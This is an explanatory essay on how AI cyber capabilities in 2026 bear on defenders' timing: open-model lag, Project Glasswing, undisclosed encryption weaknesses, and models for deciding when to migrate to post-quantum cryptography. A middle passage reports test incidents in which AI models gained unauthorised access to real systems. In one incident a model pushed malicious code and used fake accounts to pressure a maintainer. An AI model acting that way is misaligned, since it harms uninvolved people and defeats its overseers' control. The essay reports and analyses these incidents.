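Such controls are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. AISI therefore measures how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, but on the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

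Open models are often cheaper as well. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. For the price of one attempt with either closed model, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's, although the extra attempts would achieve nothing if the model always got stuck at the same step.

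Sometimes a developer announces the date on which everyone will have access. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment appeared four days before the planned release, according to Forkast (2026). Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechInformed confirms. The announcement gave at least *A* + *D* a date, but anyone who waited for the official assessment had less than a week to act on it.

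### When someone will use it

No evaluation measures *U*. Cost gives a hint, because many more people can manage a run that takes $168 and no human help than one that needs a team of experts. But no one can infer from a low cost whom an attacker will choose, or when. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how AI abilities will work against defended, real-world systems.

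The formula also assumes that somebody decides to misuse the model. In several tests in 2026, models entered or attacked real systems though nobody had intended them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

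Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. So the January intrusion came about seven months before anybody recognised it as a warning.

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reports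 that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened test security.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore want testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, though Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because they recognise tests more often, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

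Y2K tests could also do damage. One caused a nuclear station's safety display to fail for five hours, but the engineers knew which system they were putting at risk. In the 2026 incidents, the people at risk had no part in the testing. For them, *D* and *U* were both zero, and they were warned only during the intrusion or afterward.

### How much notice evaluations can give

These incidents are a reason to isolate tests properly, but testing should continue because the first evidence of a new ability would otherwise often be an attack. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level based on early results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch later that month. The developer and the government had AISI's results before the public, which saw them about two weeks after the launch.

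Repeated tests can also support a forecast, and the lag between closed and open models has so far been easier to predict than the growth of ability. In July AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so the estimate implied that an open model would catch up between October and January. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new ranges. This is only one correct prediction, with a fairly wide window, but AISI had made the estimate beforehand and the new model's results could have contradicted it.

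With the same lag, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the lag may change, and a jump as large as the one on Zero Energy may take longer to copy. A developer could also decide not to publish its weights.

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". A few months may be enough for an organisation that only has to install fixes its suppliers have already written, but the large Y2K programmes needed much longer. GAO expected testing alone to take more than a year for the most important systems, so an agency that began such a programme when a closed model first showed an ability would probably still be testing when an open model caught up.

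## Two warnings from AI tests in 2026: software flaws and encryption

In 2026, AI companies twice warned defenders about dangers they had found while testing their own models. The April warning was about flaws in ordinary software, and the December warning was about the encryption that protects the internet. Neither came with a deadline, so organisations had to decide how fast to work without knowing how long they had.

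### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other people's passwords. To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a way of triggering the mistake on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help.

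At first Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and security experts. Under Project Glasswing, which it announced the same day, large software suppliers could find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar model. Three days later Anil Dash, an American technology writer, published *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026), an essay about the likely effects. He names Google, Microsoft and Apple among the companies with early access. He writes that the new models had already found decades-old flaws in platforms that people thought extremely secure, and that they could combine several flaws into one attack. His figures for the improvement over earlier tools range from about ten times to hundreds of times, though he was partly repeating what he had been told.

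Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. Somebody has to confirm the flaw and write, test and release a correction, and every user has to install it. The release puts users who are slow to install it in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the corrected program with the old one and work out what was wrong.

Google, Microsoft and Apple have paid staff for this work. But most software also contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain this code in their spare time, and companies build on it partly because they assume somebody else has checked it. Dash reports that these maintainers were already struggling with a flood of useless AI-written contributions, and now had to pick out the real security reports from the rest.

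Worthless reports can take up much of the volunteers' time. Suppose a project's volunteers have ten hours a week between them, and need one hour to check a report and four more to repair a real flaw. Twenty real reports would take them 100 hours, or ten weeks. If 80 worthless reports arrive in the same period, checking them adds 80 hours, and the work takes 18 weeks.

Dash expects some projects to give up. Companies have promised them money and other help, but he considers the sums small compared with what investors have put into AI. High pay brought retired programmers back for the Y2K repairs, but volunteers under pressure can stop working. His forecast may be too pessimistic if AI models also become good at writing fixes, though someone would still have to check each fix before releasing it.

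### How long the head start lasted

The suppliers' head start lasted until attackers could use a comparable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, came out in November. By this measure the head start was less than eight months, although the open model may be weaker at finding new flaws in code.

Eight months is a short time for work on this scale. Even the busiest stretch of the U.S. federal Y2K repairs took ten months, and agencies had begun many of them years earlier.

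Nobody could set a deadline for the repairs, so officials and companies gave rough estimates. In June intelligence agencies said in a joint statement that the time left was months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the threatened targets. Later in the year, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

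Such estimates are hard to prove wrong because people can repeat a warning of "months" every few months, whereas anyone who had predicted disaster for 1 January 2000 had to explain themselves on 2 January. Some of the letter's signatories also had a commercial interest. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they wrote of a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell that AI. But the danger was real. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

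The NCSC gave more practical advice on 1 December, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Setting this target does not require a forecast of when attackers will find a particular flaw, because the hours can be counted from the known time when the supplier releases the fix.

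The advice also suggests that eight months of early access had not made software safe enough for the NCSC to relax. The number of machines running corrected software would be a better measure of progress than the number of flaws that Glasswing's members found. Dash expected that millions of devices would never get their updates.

### Whether "Y2K 2.0" is a good comparison

Dash compares the situation to Y2K because organisations everywhere have to update their systems at about the same time. But he notes that in this version of the problem, nobody knows which systems "are still using two digits to store the date" or when the new millennium starts.

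The Y2K comparison works well for shared software. A correction to a widely used open-source program protects everyone who receives it, as suppliers' date corrections did. In both cases, an organisation first has to list its programs, because it cannot update ones it does not know it has.

The Y2K precedent works less well for predicting what happens to those who do not make repairs. The effect of a date fault on a system depended on how that system used dates. If 990 of 1,000 firms had corrected a faulty program by the end of 1999, mostly only the other ten would have had trouble. With a security flaw, a criminal can search the internet for the ten firms that have not fixed it, attack them, and perhaps use them to reach the firms they do business with. The last few repairs therefore matter more than they did for Y2K.

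Fix on failure is also a worse policy against attackers, because it depends on someone noticing the failure. Dash expects some intruders to stay hidden and wait, so the owner may not know there is anything to repair until long after the damage has begun. Even someone who thinks most of the Y2K spending was wasted has reason to correct security flaws in advance.

The best objection to calling the problem a second Y2K is that the threat keeps changing, as OMB said of computer security in 2000. Programmers who had expanded a date field never had to look at it again, but a program that one model has searched may still contain flaws that the next model will find. Dash partly accepts this, since he thinks people will have to change how they write and share software and sometimes ask whether a device needs to be online.

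His estimate of the time left has proved less accurate. He ended his essay by saying it was "about ten minutes until the new millennium", but more than four months later, the companies behind the open letter still thought that organisations had months left.

### The weaknesses in encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each side sends a public number and keeps a related secret one, and the connection is safe as long as nobody can calculate the secret number from the public one. To do that in RSA, an attacker would have to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large public number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation, with points on a curve, that is also easy to do but very hard to reverse. The same methods produce digital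 signatures, which prove who issued a message or software.

A large enough quantum computer could undo both calculations. None exists yet, but the American standards agency NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. Organisations had begun to adopt these standards well before December 2026.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects secret American networks, issued a notice telling the owners and suppliers of those networks to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). Besides quantum computers, it gave a new reason: AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the encryption already in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, NSA added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".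 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the notice and called such warnings "quite rare".

The companies identified themselves three days later in a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. Suppliers cannot correct them as they would a programming mistake, so users have to change to different mathematics. Both companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders do not know when the danger might arrive or how long the government had known about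 it.

Britain heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. On 5 December the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told the public that there was no evidence that modern encryption had been broadly compromised, and that Canadians could keep trusting it.

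Dash had predicted in April that almost all other leading AI companies would be far more reckless than Anthropic once they had models with similar abilities. OpenAI behaved much as Anthropic did here, but this is only one case, and both companies were working closely with the government.

### The lattice results of 30 November

Many people confused the warning with research that Anthropic had published two days before the NSA notice. The research concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), for example, linked the notice to that research. Whitehouse said the next day that the two were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies confirmed in their statement of 5 December that the two were unrelated.

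The confusion mattered because a manager who took the two findings for one might have concluded that the new encryption standards were unsafe and put off adopting them. The secret weaknesses are in the old encryption and are a reason to replace it sooner. The lattice papers concern its intended replacement, and Otto quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the replacement's mathematics over the long run. But Anthropic said that the lattice method did not break the new standards in practice, and the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

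### What the move to post-quantum cryptography involves

The work follows much the same order as a Y2K programme. NSA tells organisations to list the encryption they depend on, assess the risks, and then decide what to replace first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) adds that an executive should take charge and organisations should ask suppliers which standards their products will support and when. Encryption is in almost everything, including phones, cloud services and connected devices, so the Centre expects the work to take "years, not months".

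Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, just as programs exchanging dates had to agree on the century. But if two computers share no new method, they can often fall back on an old one that both still accept. Somebody has to check for this, because the connection will have only the old protection and users will not notice.

Equipment that checks signatures in its hardware is the hardest to upgrade. Many devices run only software that carries the maker's signature, and the method for checking it may be fixed in a chip. Attackers who learned to forge the signature could install their own software, and the owner might have to replace the whole device. NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures now, because a device bought without them could stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

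Both agencies also ask for cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that engineers can later change the encryption method through an update. Devices need spare memory and processing power for this, since nobody knows what the next method will require. Agility is more like date expansion than windowing in the Y2K repairs, because it costs more at the start but saves the next generation from repeating the search.

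Late encryption repairs also protect less than late Y2K repairs did. A program corrected on 31 December 1999 worked as well in January as one corrected in 1996. But attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption, and the NSA believes attackers are already collecting such messages. Suppose a hospital sends a record in 2027 that must stay private for ten years, and attackers record it. The hospital changes its encryption in 2030, and the attackers learn to break the old method in 2032. They can then read the record five years too early, although the hospital finished its repairs two years before the attack was possible. Mosca's inequality, a rule for when to change encryption, builds on this point.

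### Target dates from 2027 to 2035

Governments had set target dates for the move before the December warning, with quantum computers in mind. An executive order in June 2026 brought the American federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google had chosen 2029 for its own systems, as Otto reports. On 1 October, NSA (2026) repeated the rules for national security systems. New commercial systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and by 2030 agencies should phase out older ones that cannot. Britain's target for the most important work is the start of 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

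| Organisation | What the target covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | The whole transition | 2030 |
| NCSC | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | High-priority systems | 2031 |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Remaining systems | 2035 |

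Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish "several years out". Their new target left them less than seven months from the date of their statement, and they want their critical systems ready sooner. Google's target leaves about three years, and Canada's final target leaves up to nine.

The companies know what they found, so the change in their plans is evidence that they take it seriously. However, a target also depends on what an organisation can manage. Both companies are young and presumably have little old equipment, while a government has to consider machines installed decades ago. Foreign governments are also likely to spy on the companies, which would embarrass themselves if they urged everyone else to hurry but moved slowly.

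The NCSC knew at least something about the discovery and did not change its date. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. The British date may reflect a calm view of the danger or a realistic view of how long the work takes, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Some official dates will probably move, since NIST announced on 3 December that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for withdrawing the old standards. By then the response to the warning was mostly statements, which is unsurprising after one day. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the American guidance and promised to help others follow it.

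### Judging urgency when the details are secret

An engineer who found a date fault in a controller could describe it publicly without making it worse. Companies kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, and Congress could reduce that fear with the disclosure Act of 1998. A similar law would not solve the problem with the encryption weaknesses, because attackers could learn from a full description how to exploit them.

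Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the supplier has a correction ready. For an ordinary program, that may take only weeks or months. For encryption, the replacement already exists, but installing it worldwide will take years, and the secret may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, so a third could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI make this point themselves, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

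Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm and helped cryptographers see which ideas to distrust. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought that AI could hardly have become good at such attacks at a better time, since the world was choosing its new methods. This is true of the new methods, but the December findings concerned old ones that people still relied on.

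Secrecy makes the danger very hard to measure, partly because cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. They call a method broken if an attack takes less work than it should, even if the attack is still far beyond anyone's means. The best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker can do a billion billion steps per second. A new method that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be hundreds of millions of times faster than the old one but would still take about 40,000 years. One that needs 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. A cryptographer would call the curve broken in both cases, but an organisation would respond to them very differently. The step counts for the new method are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

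People outside the secret therefore looked for clues. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of them:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were both affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which algorithms the NSA guidance singled out. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
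- Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was broken, and gave the usual warning about that word.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the notices. He called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

None of these clues is confirmation, and they may not be independent, since people who follow the same few sources tend to reach the same conclusions. Valsorda's inference is the easiest to check because NSA's guidance is public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that NSA told operators to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that commonly protect websites. But NSA could have listed a method simply because it was unapproved.

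In its statement of 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged organisations to hurry, but it named no algorithms and, as Soghoian reads it, did not address the secret findings. That left NSA as the most useful source of technical information. Soghoian points out that many cryptographers distrust NSA because its other job is to break encryption. He also asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and was using them, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

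Claims about Y2K were much easier to check, because a customer who doubted a supplier could test a system by setting its clock forward. Outsiders cannot test the December claims in this way because the details are secret, but the NCSC has said the discovery is valid, which gives the claims some support beyond the companies and the American government.

The secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. Late starters on Y2K could skip checking lifts because others had already found them safe. If people knew that the weakness affected only one family of elliptic curves, they could replace those first and leave the rest for later. Without that knowledge, they have to treat all the old methods alike. Soghoian fears a Y2K-style upgrade without Y2K's years of planning and testing, in which hurried changes themselves take important systems out of service. The faulty repair at the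 American satellite ground station suggests that he is right to worry.

Publishing the names of the algorithms without the methods would let defenders set priorities, but it would also tell every well-equipped attacker which algorithms to target with a model, and knowing that an attack exists often makes it much easier to find. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many attackers have already guessed the names. If Valsorda and Schneier are right about the curve, official silence now keeps the information mainly from people who do not follow cryptographers online.

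Most of the advice in the first days was to move quickly without panicking. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods promptly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement similarly. This advice is reasonable because the secret details affect the order of the work more than the work itself. An organisation has to replace RSA and elliptic curves in any case, and it can find out for itself how long its data must stay private and which devices it cannot update.

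## Models for deciding when to start repairs without a known date

If a danger is known to arrive at time *T* and the repairs take time *R*, work has to begin by *T* − *R*. A bank that needed 30 months to repair a program due to fail on 1 January 2000 had to start by 1 July 1997. Its estimate of *R* could be wrong, so a sensible bank left a margin. Thomas recalls that most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, a year early.

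For an undated hazard nobody knows *T*, so managers can only attach probabilities to it.

### A danger that could arrive at any time

In the simplest model, the danger is equally likely to arrive in any week, however long people have already waited. If it arrives at a rate of λ per year, the probability that it comes before the repairs are finished is

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*R*)

If a danger arrives at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year, the average wait is five years. Repairs that take four years still have about a 55 per cent chance of finishing too late, even if work begins today (1 − e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.55). This is because a few very long waits pull up the average, while half of all arrivals come within three and a half years. Repairs that take one year finish too late about 18 per cent of the time.

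This model has no last safe starting date. Four-year repairs have a 55 per cent chance of being late if they start today, 63 per cent if they start in a year and 70 per cent if they start in two. The risk rises gradually, so no particular day forces a decision. If the danger has not arrived by next December, the average wait from then is still five years, and repairs started then still have a 55 per cent chance of being late. The argument for waiting one more year will be just as persuasive then, so a manager who accepts it every time will never start.

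Late repairs are still worth making because they shorten the time the system is exposed. The table shows the average time between the danger's arrival and the end of the repairs, counted as zero when the repairs finish first. The rate is again 20 per cent a year.

| Time the repairs take | Chance of finishing late, starting now | Average exposure, starting now | Average exposure, starting in a year |
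|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 55% | 15.0 months | 22.1 months |
| 2 years | 33% | 4.2 months | 8.9 months |
| 1 year | 18% | 1.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 3 months | 5% | 0.1 months | 1.7 months |

Cutting the repair time from four years to one reduces the average exposure from 15 months to about one month, because shorter repairs are late less often and by less time. Delay also adds more exposure when repairs are slow. Waiting a year adds seven months for a four-year repair but less than two months for a three-month one.

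### Mosca's inequality

Encryption needs an extra term, because attackers can record a message now and read it years later. The mathematician Michele Mosca, who runs the security company evolutionQ, gave his name to the usual rule. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time have to change their encryption sooner than others. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration takes, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some of the data is exposed if

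*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 6, and its encryption will last 12. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 16 years, which is longer than the encryption will last. A message sent today is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 10. A message sent on the last day of the migration has to stay secret until year 16, but an attacker who recorded it can read it from year 12. Any message sent with the old encryption after year 2 has the same problem, so the organisation should have finished migrating by year 2 and begun four years ago. If the data needs no lasting secrecy, *x* is zero and the rule reduces to *T* − *R*.

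Migration time is often the largest term in the sum. Campbell (2025), in *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, estimates 5 to 7 years for small firms and 12 to 15 or more for large ones. These figures are one researcher's synthesis of expert opinion, and firms may migrate faster now that governments have told them to hurry.

Nobody knows *z*, so people ask experts. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) puts the experts' average estimate of the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how one reads their answers. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani) surveyed 26 experts, who thought the timeline had accelerated. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) gives their new estimates as 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen,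 and fits curves to both ends of these ranges. On those curves, a large firm that needs 12 years to migrate has a 37 to 58 per cent chance of finishing too late, even if its data needs no lasting secrecy.

The rate in the curves also rises over time, so a quiet year is followed by a more dangerous one. The survey asked only about quantum computers, but the encryption could also fail through a mathematical weakness of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026. This second possibility can only make the date earlier.

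People disagree about how useful the inequality is when *z* is so uncertain. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) defends it by arguing that nobody needs to know *z*, because any statistically significant chance of a break while the data is still secret makes migration rational today. That claim is too strong because it ignores what the data is worth. A small chance of someone reading a restaurant's old bookings does not justify an expensive project. Shaw objects that the rule gives only a yes or a no, based on a single guess at the date. An organisation with a hundred systems might get a yes for eighty of them and still not know which to migrate first.

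Probabilities show the effect of delay even when the answer is already yes. In Gupta's model of an organisation with *x* = 10 and *y* = 6, delaying the start of migration from 2026 to 2030 raised the expected share of the secrecy period in which the data was exposed from 37 to 54 per cent.

### What another year of delay costs

Shaw proposes asking what each further year of delay costs, in money. For recorded messages the answer is

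cost of delay per year = *r* × *h* × *I*

Here *r* is the loss if one year's new data became public, *h* is the share of that data attackers can record, and *I* is the probability that someone breaks the encryption while the data still matters and before an ordinary thief has stolen it.

Suppose the records a hospital produces each year would cost 2 million dollars if disclosed, attackers can capture half of them, and *I* is 30 per cent. A year's delay then costs 300,000 dollars. If the migration costs 3 million, putting it off for a year saves 240,000 in interest at 8 per cent, so the hospital should start. But if better tools will make the work 5 per cent cheaper next year, waiting saves another 150,000, and the hospital should wait. Late starters on Y2K saved money through better tools.

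Shaw applied the method to four publicly documented software systems. In a national identity platform, the packets of personal data sent from enrolment centres must stay secret for 50 years. For these packets, delay cost about 801,000 dollars a year because of quantum computers, compared with 10,000 because of ordinary hacking. They moved from sixth to first on the list of repairs. In a banking platform, where records matter for 5 to 15 years, the order did not change.

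For the most important data in each system, Shaw attributed 73 to 91 per cent of the uncertainty in the cost to the value of the data and the rate at which new data replaced old, and only 3 to 17 per cent to the date the quantum computer arrives. An organisation may therefore be able to decide what to repair first without knowing when the danger will come. But Shaw assumed all the inputs and has no record of real losses to compare with the results. A wider range of assumed dates would have increased the date's share of the uncertainty.

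### When waiting is reasonable

Waiting is sensible when information will arrive before the danger does, when failures will be small and separate, and when repair is quick.

Suppose a firm can replace its equipment now for 1 million dollars, or wait six months for a test that will show whether the equipment is faulty. The firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault, so waiting has an 80 per cent chance of saving the million, worth 800,000 dollars on average. If the danger arrives at a rate of 20 per cent a year, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of arriving during those six months. It does harm only if the equipment is faulty, so the chance of a failure is about 1.9 per cent. The firm should wait unless a failure would cost more than about 42 million dollars. Lift owners faced this choice in the 1990s, and those who waited for other people's tests saved their money.

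The calculation assumes that the firm can act as soon as it has the result. If the replacement takes four years, the firm may get the result early and still be exposed for most of the period that matters. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts encryption in this respect with software bugs, which people patch once they discover them.

Fix on failure also requires failures to be separate, because a repair that takes one day for one customer takes much longer if ten thousand customers ring the same engineer. Much ordinary office software met all these conditions in 1999, and Quiggin thought fix on failure was appropriate for it. Encryption meets none of them, because its users depend on the same few methods, replacing it takes years, and the people who know most about the new weaknesses are keeping them secret.

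### How an attacker changes the calculation

Unlike a date fault, an attacker can respond to what the owner does. *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment* models a firm that can pay for protection now or put off the decision. A firm that waits saves its money if no attack comes, but if one does, it keeps only part of the benefit that early protection would have brought.

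Suppose protection costs a firm $1 million. If an attack comes, early protection prevents $5 million of damage and late protection prevents $3 million. If no attack comes, protection is worth nothing. The firm does better to wait as long as the chance of an attack is below one in three. But in this model an attacker gains more from a firm that has waited than from one that has already invested. If attackers can observe or guess that the firm is waiting, an attack becomes more likely, and its chance may rise above one in three.

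The rate of attack on unrepaired firms can rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose criminals attack two of ten similar firms each year, so each firm faces a 20 per cent risk. If eight firms repair their systems and the criminals turn to the other two, each of the two can expect an attack every year. The constant rate in the simple model is then much too low for the last firms to make repairs. Attackers can also save a flaw until they can use it against many targets at once.

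Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) showed in a game-theoretic model that defenders who react to attacks can do about as well as those who invest beforehand, even on worst-case assumptions about the attacker. The defenders have to learn from all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. This is a good argument against trying to protect everything in advance, and it suits a company that faces frequent, modest attacks. It is much less useful against a danger whose first appearance could be ruinous, because the defender has no past attacks to learn from.

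### Dates set by policy

In his 2017 lecture, Thomas said people had accepted dangers without thinking, including the world's reliance on encryption that quantum computers might break. He also complained that cybersecurity has no deadline to compel action. One answer is to set a deadline anyway, as governments have done for post-quantum cryptography. Managers can then work backwards from the date, and customers can press their suppliers to meet it.

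An invented deadline is weaker than a real one because the people who set it can move it. Nothing breaks when it passes, so a manager who expects an extension has little reason to hurry. Penalties help, as Visa's monthly charges did. An invented date can also do harm if people take it to mean they are safe until then.

One date cannot suit every kind of data either. For example, attackers might record a message on the last day before a deadline set four years after the latest expert survey. If the message must stay secret for five more years, Shaw's curves give a 24 to 44 per cent chance that it will be exposed in that time. If it must stay secret for thirty years, the chance is about 97 per cent, although this extends the curves far beyond the fifteen years the experts were asked about. A better policy would set the earliest dates for the data that must stay secret longest, but its rules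 would be harder to explain and enforce.

### Commitments triggered by test results

Another substitute for a known date is to agree in advance what action a test result will trigger. For example, if an AI model completes a particular simulated attack, the agreement might require hospitals and water companies to install fixes within days and the developer to delay general release. Because everyone agrees before the result is known, they have less to argue about afterwards, and nobody spends money on the response until there is some evidence that it is needed.

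Setting the trigger low enough is difficult. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If defenders need two years, that length will double about five times while they work. If the dangerous level is a task that takes an expert 20 hours, they have to start when models can do tasks of about 35 minutes. Even that would be too late after a jump like those of 2026. A 35-minute trigger is also hard to justify, because models at that point cannot do anything very alarming and many people will call the response premature.

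Tests can also miss a model's ability, and a company that wrote its own trigger can reinterpret it when the result is inconvenient. An outside tester and a published definition would make reinterpreting the trigger harder, though the company would still be tempted to do it.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed that defenders prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

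Toner argues that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster, she writes, can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands by controlling chips and model weights. She thinks this can work for a while, but to work indefinitely it would need ever more intrusive surveillance, as nuclear controls would if anyone with a large garden could extract enough uranium for a bomb.

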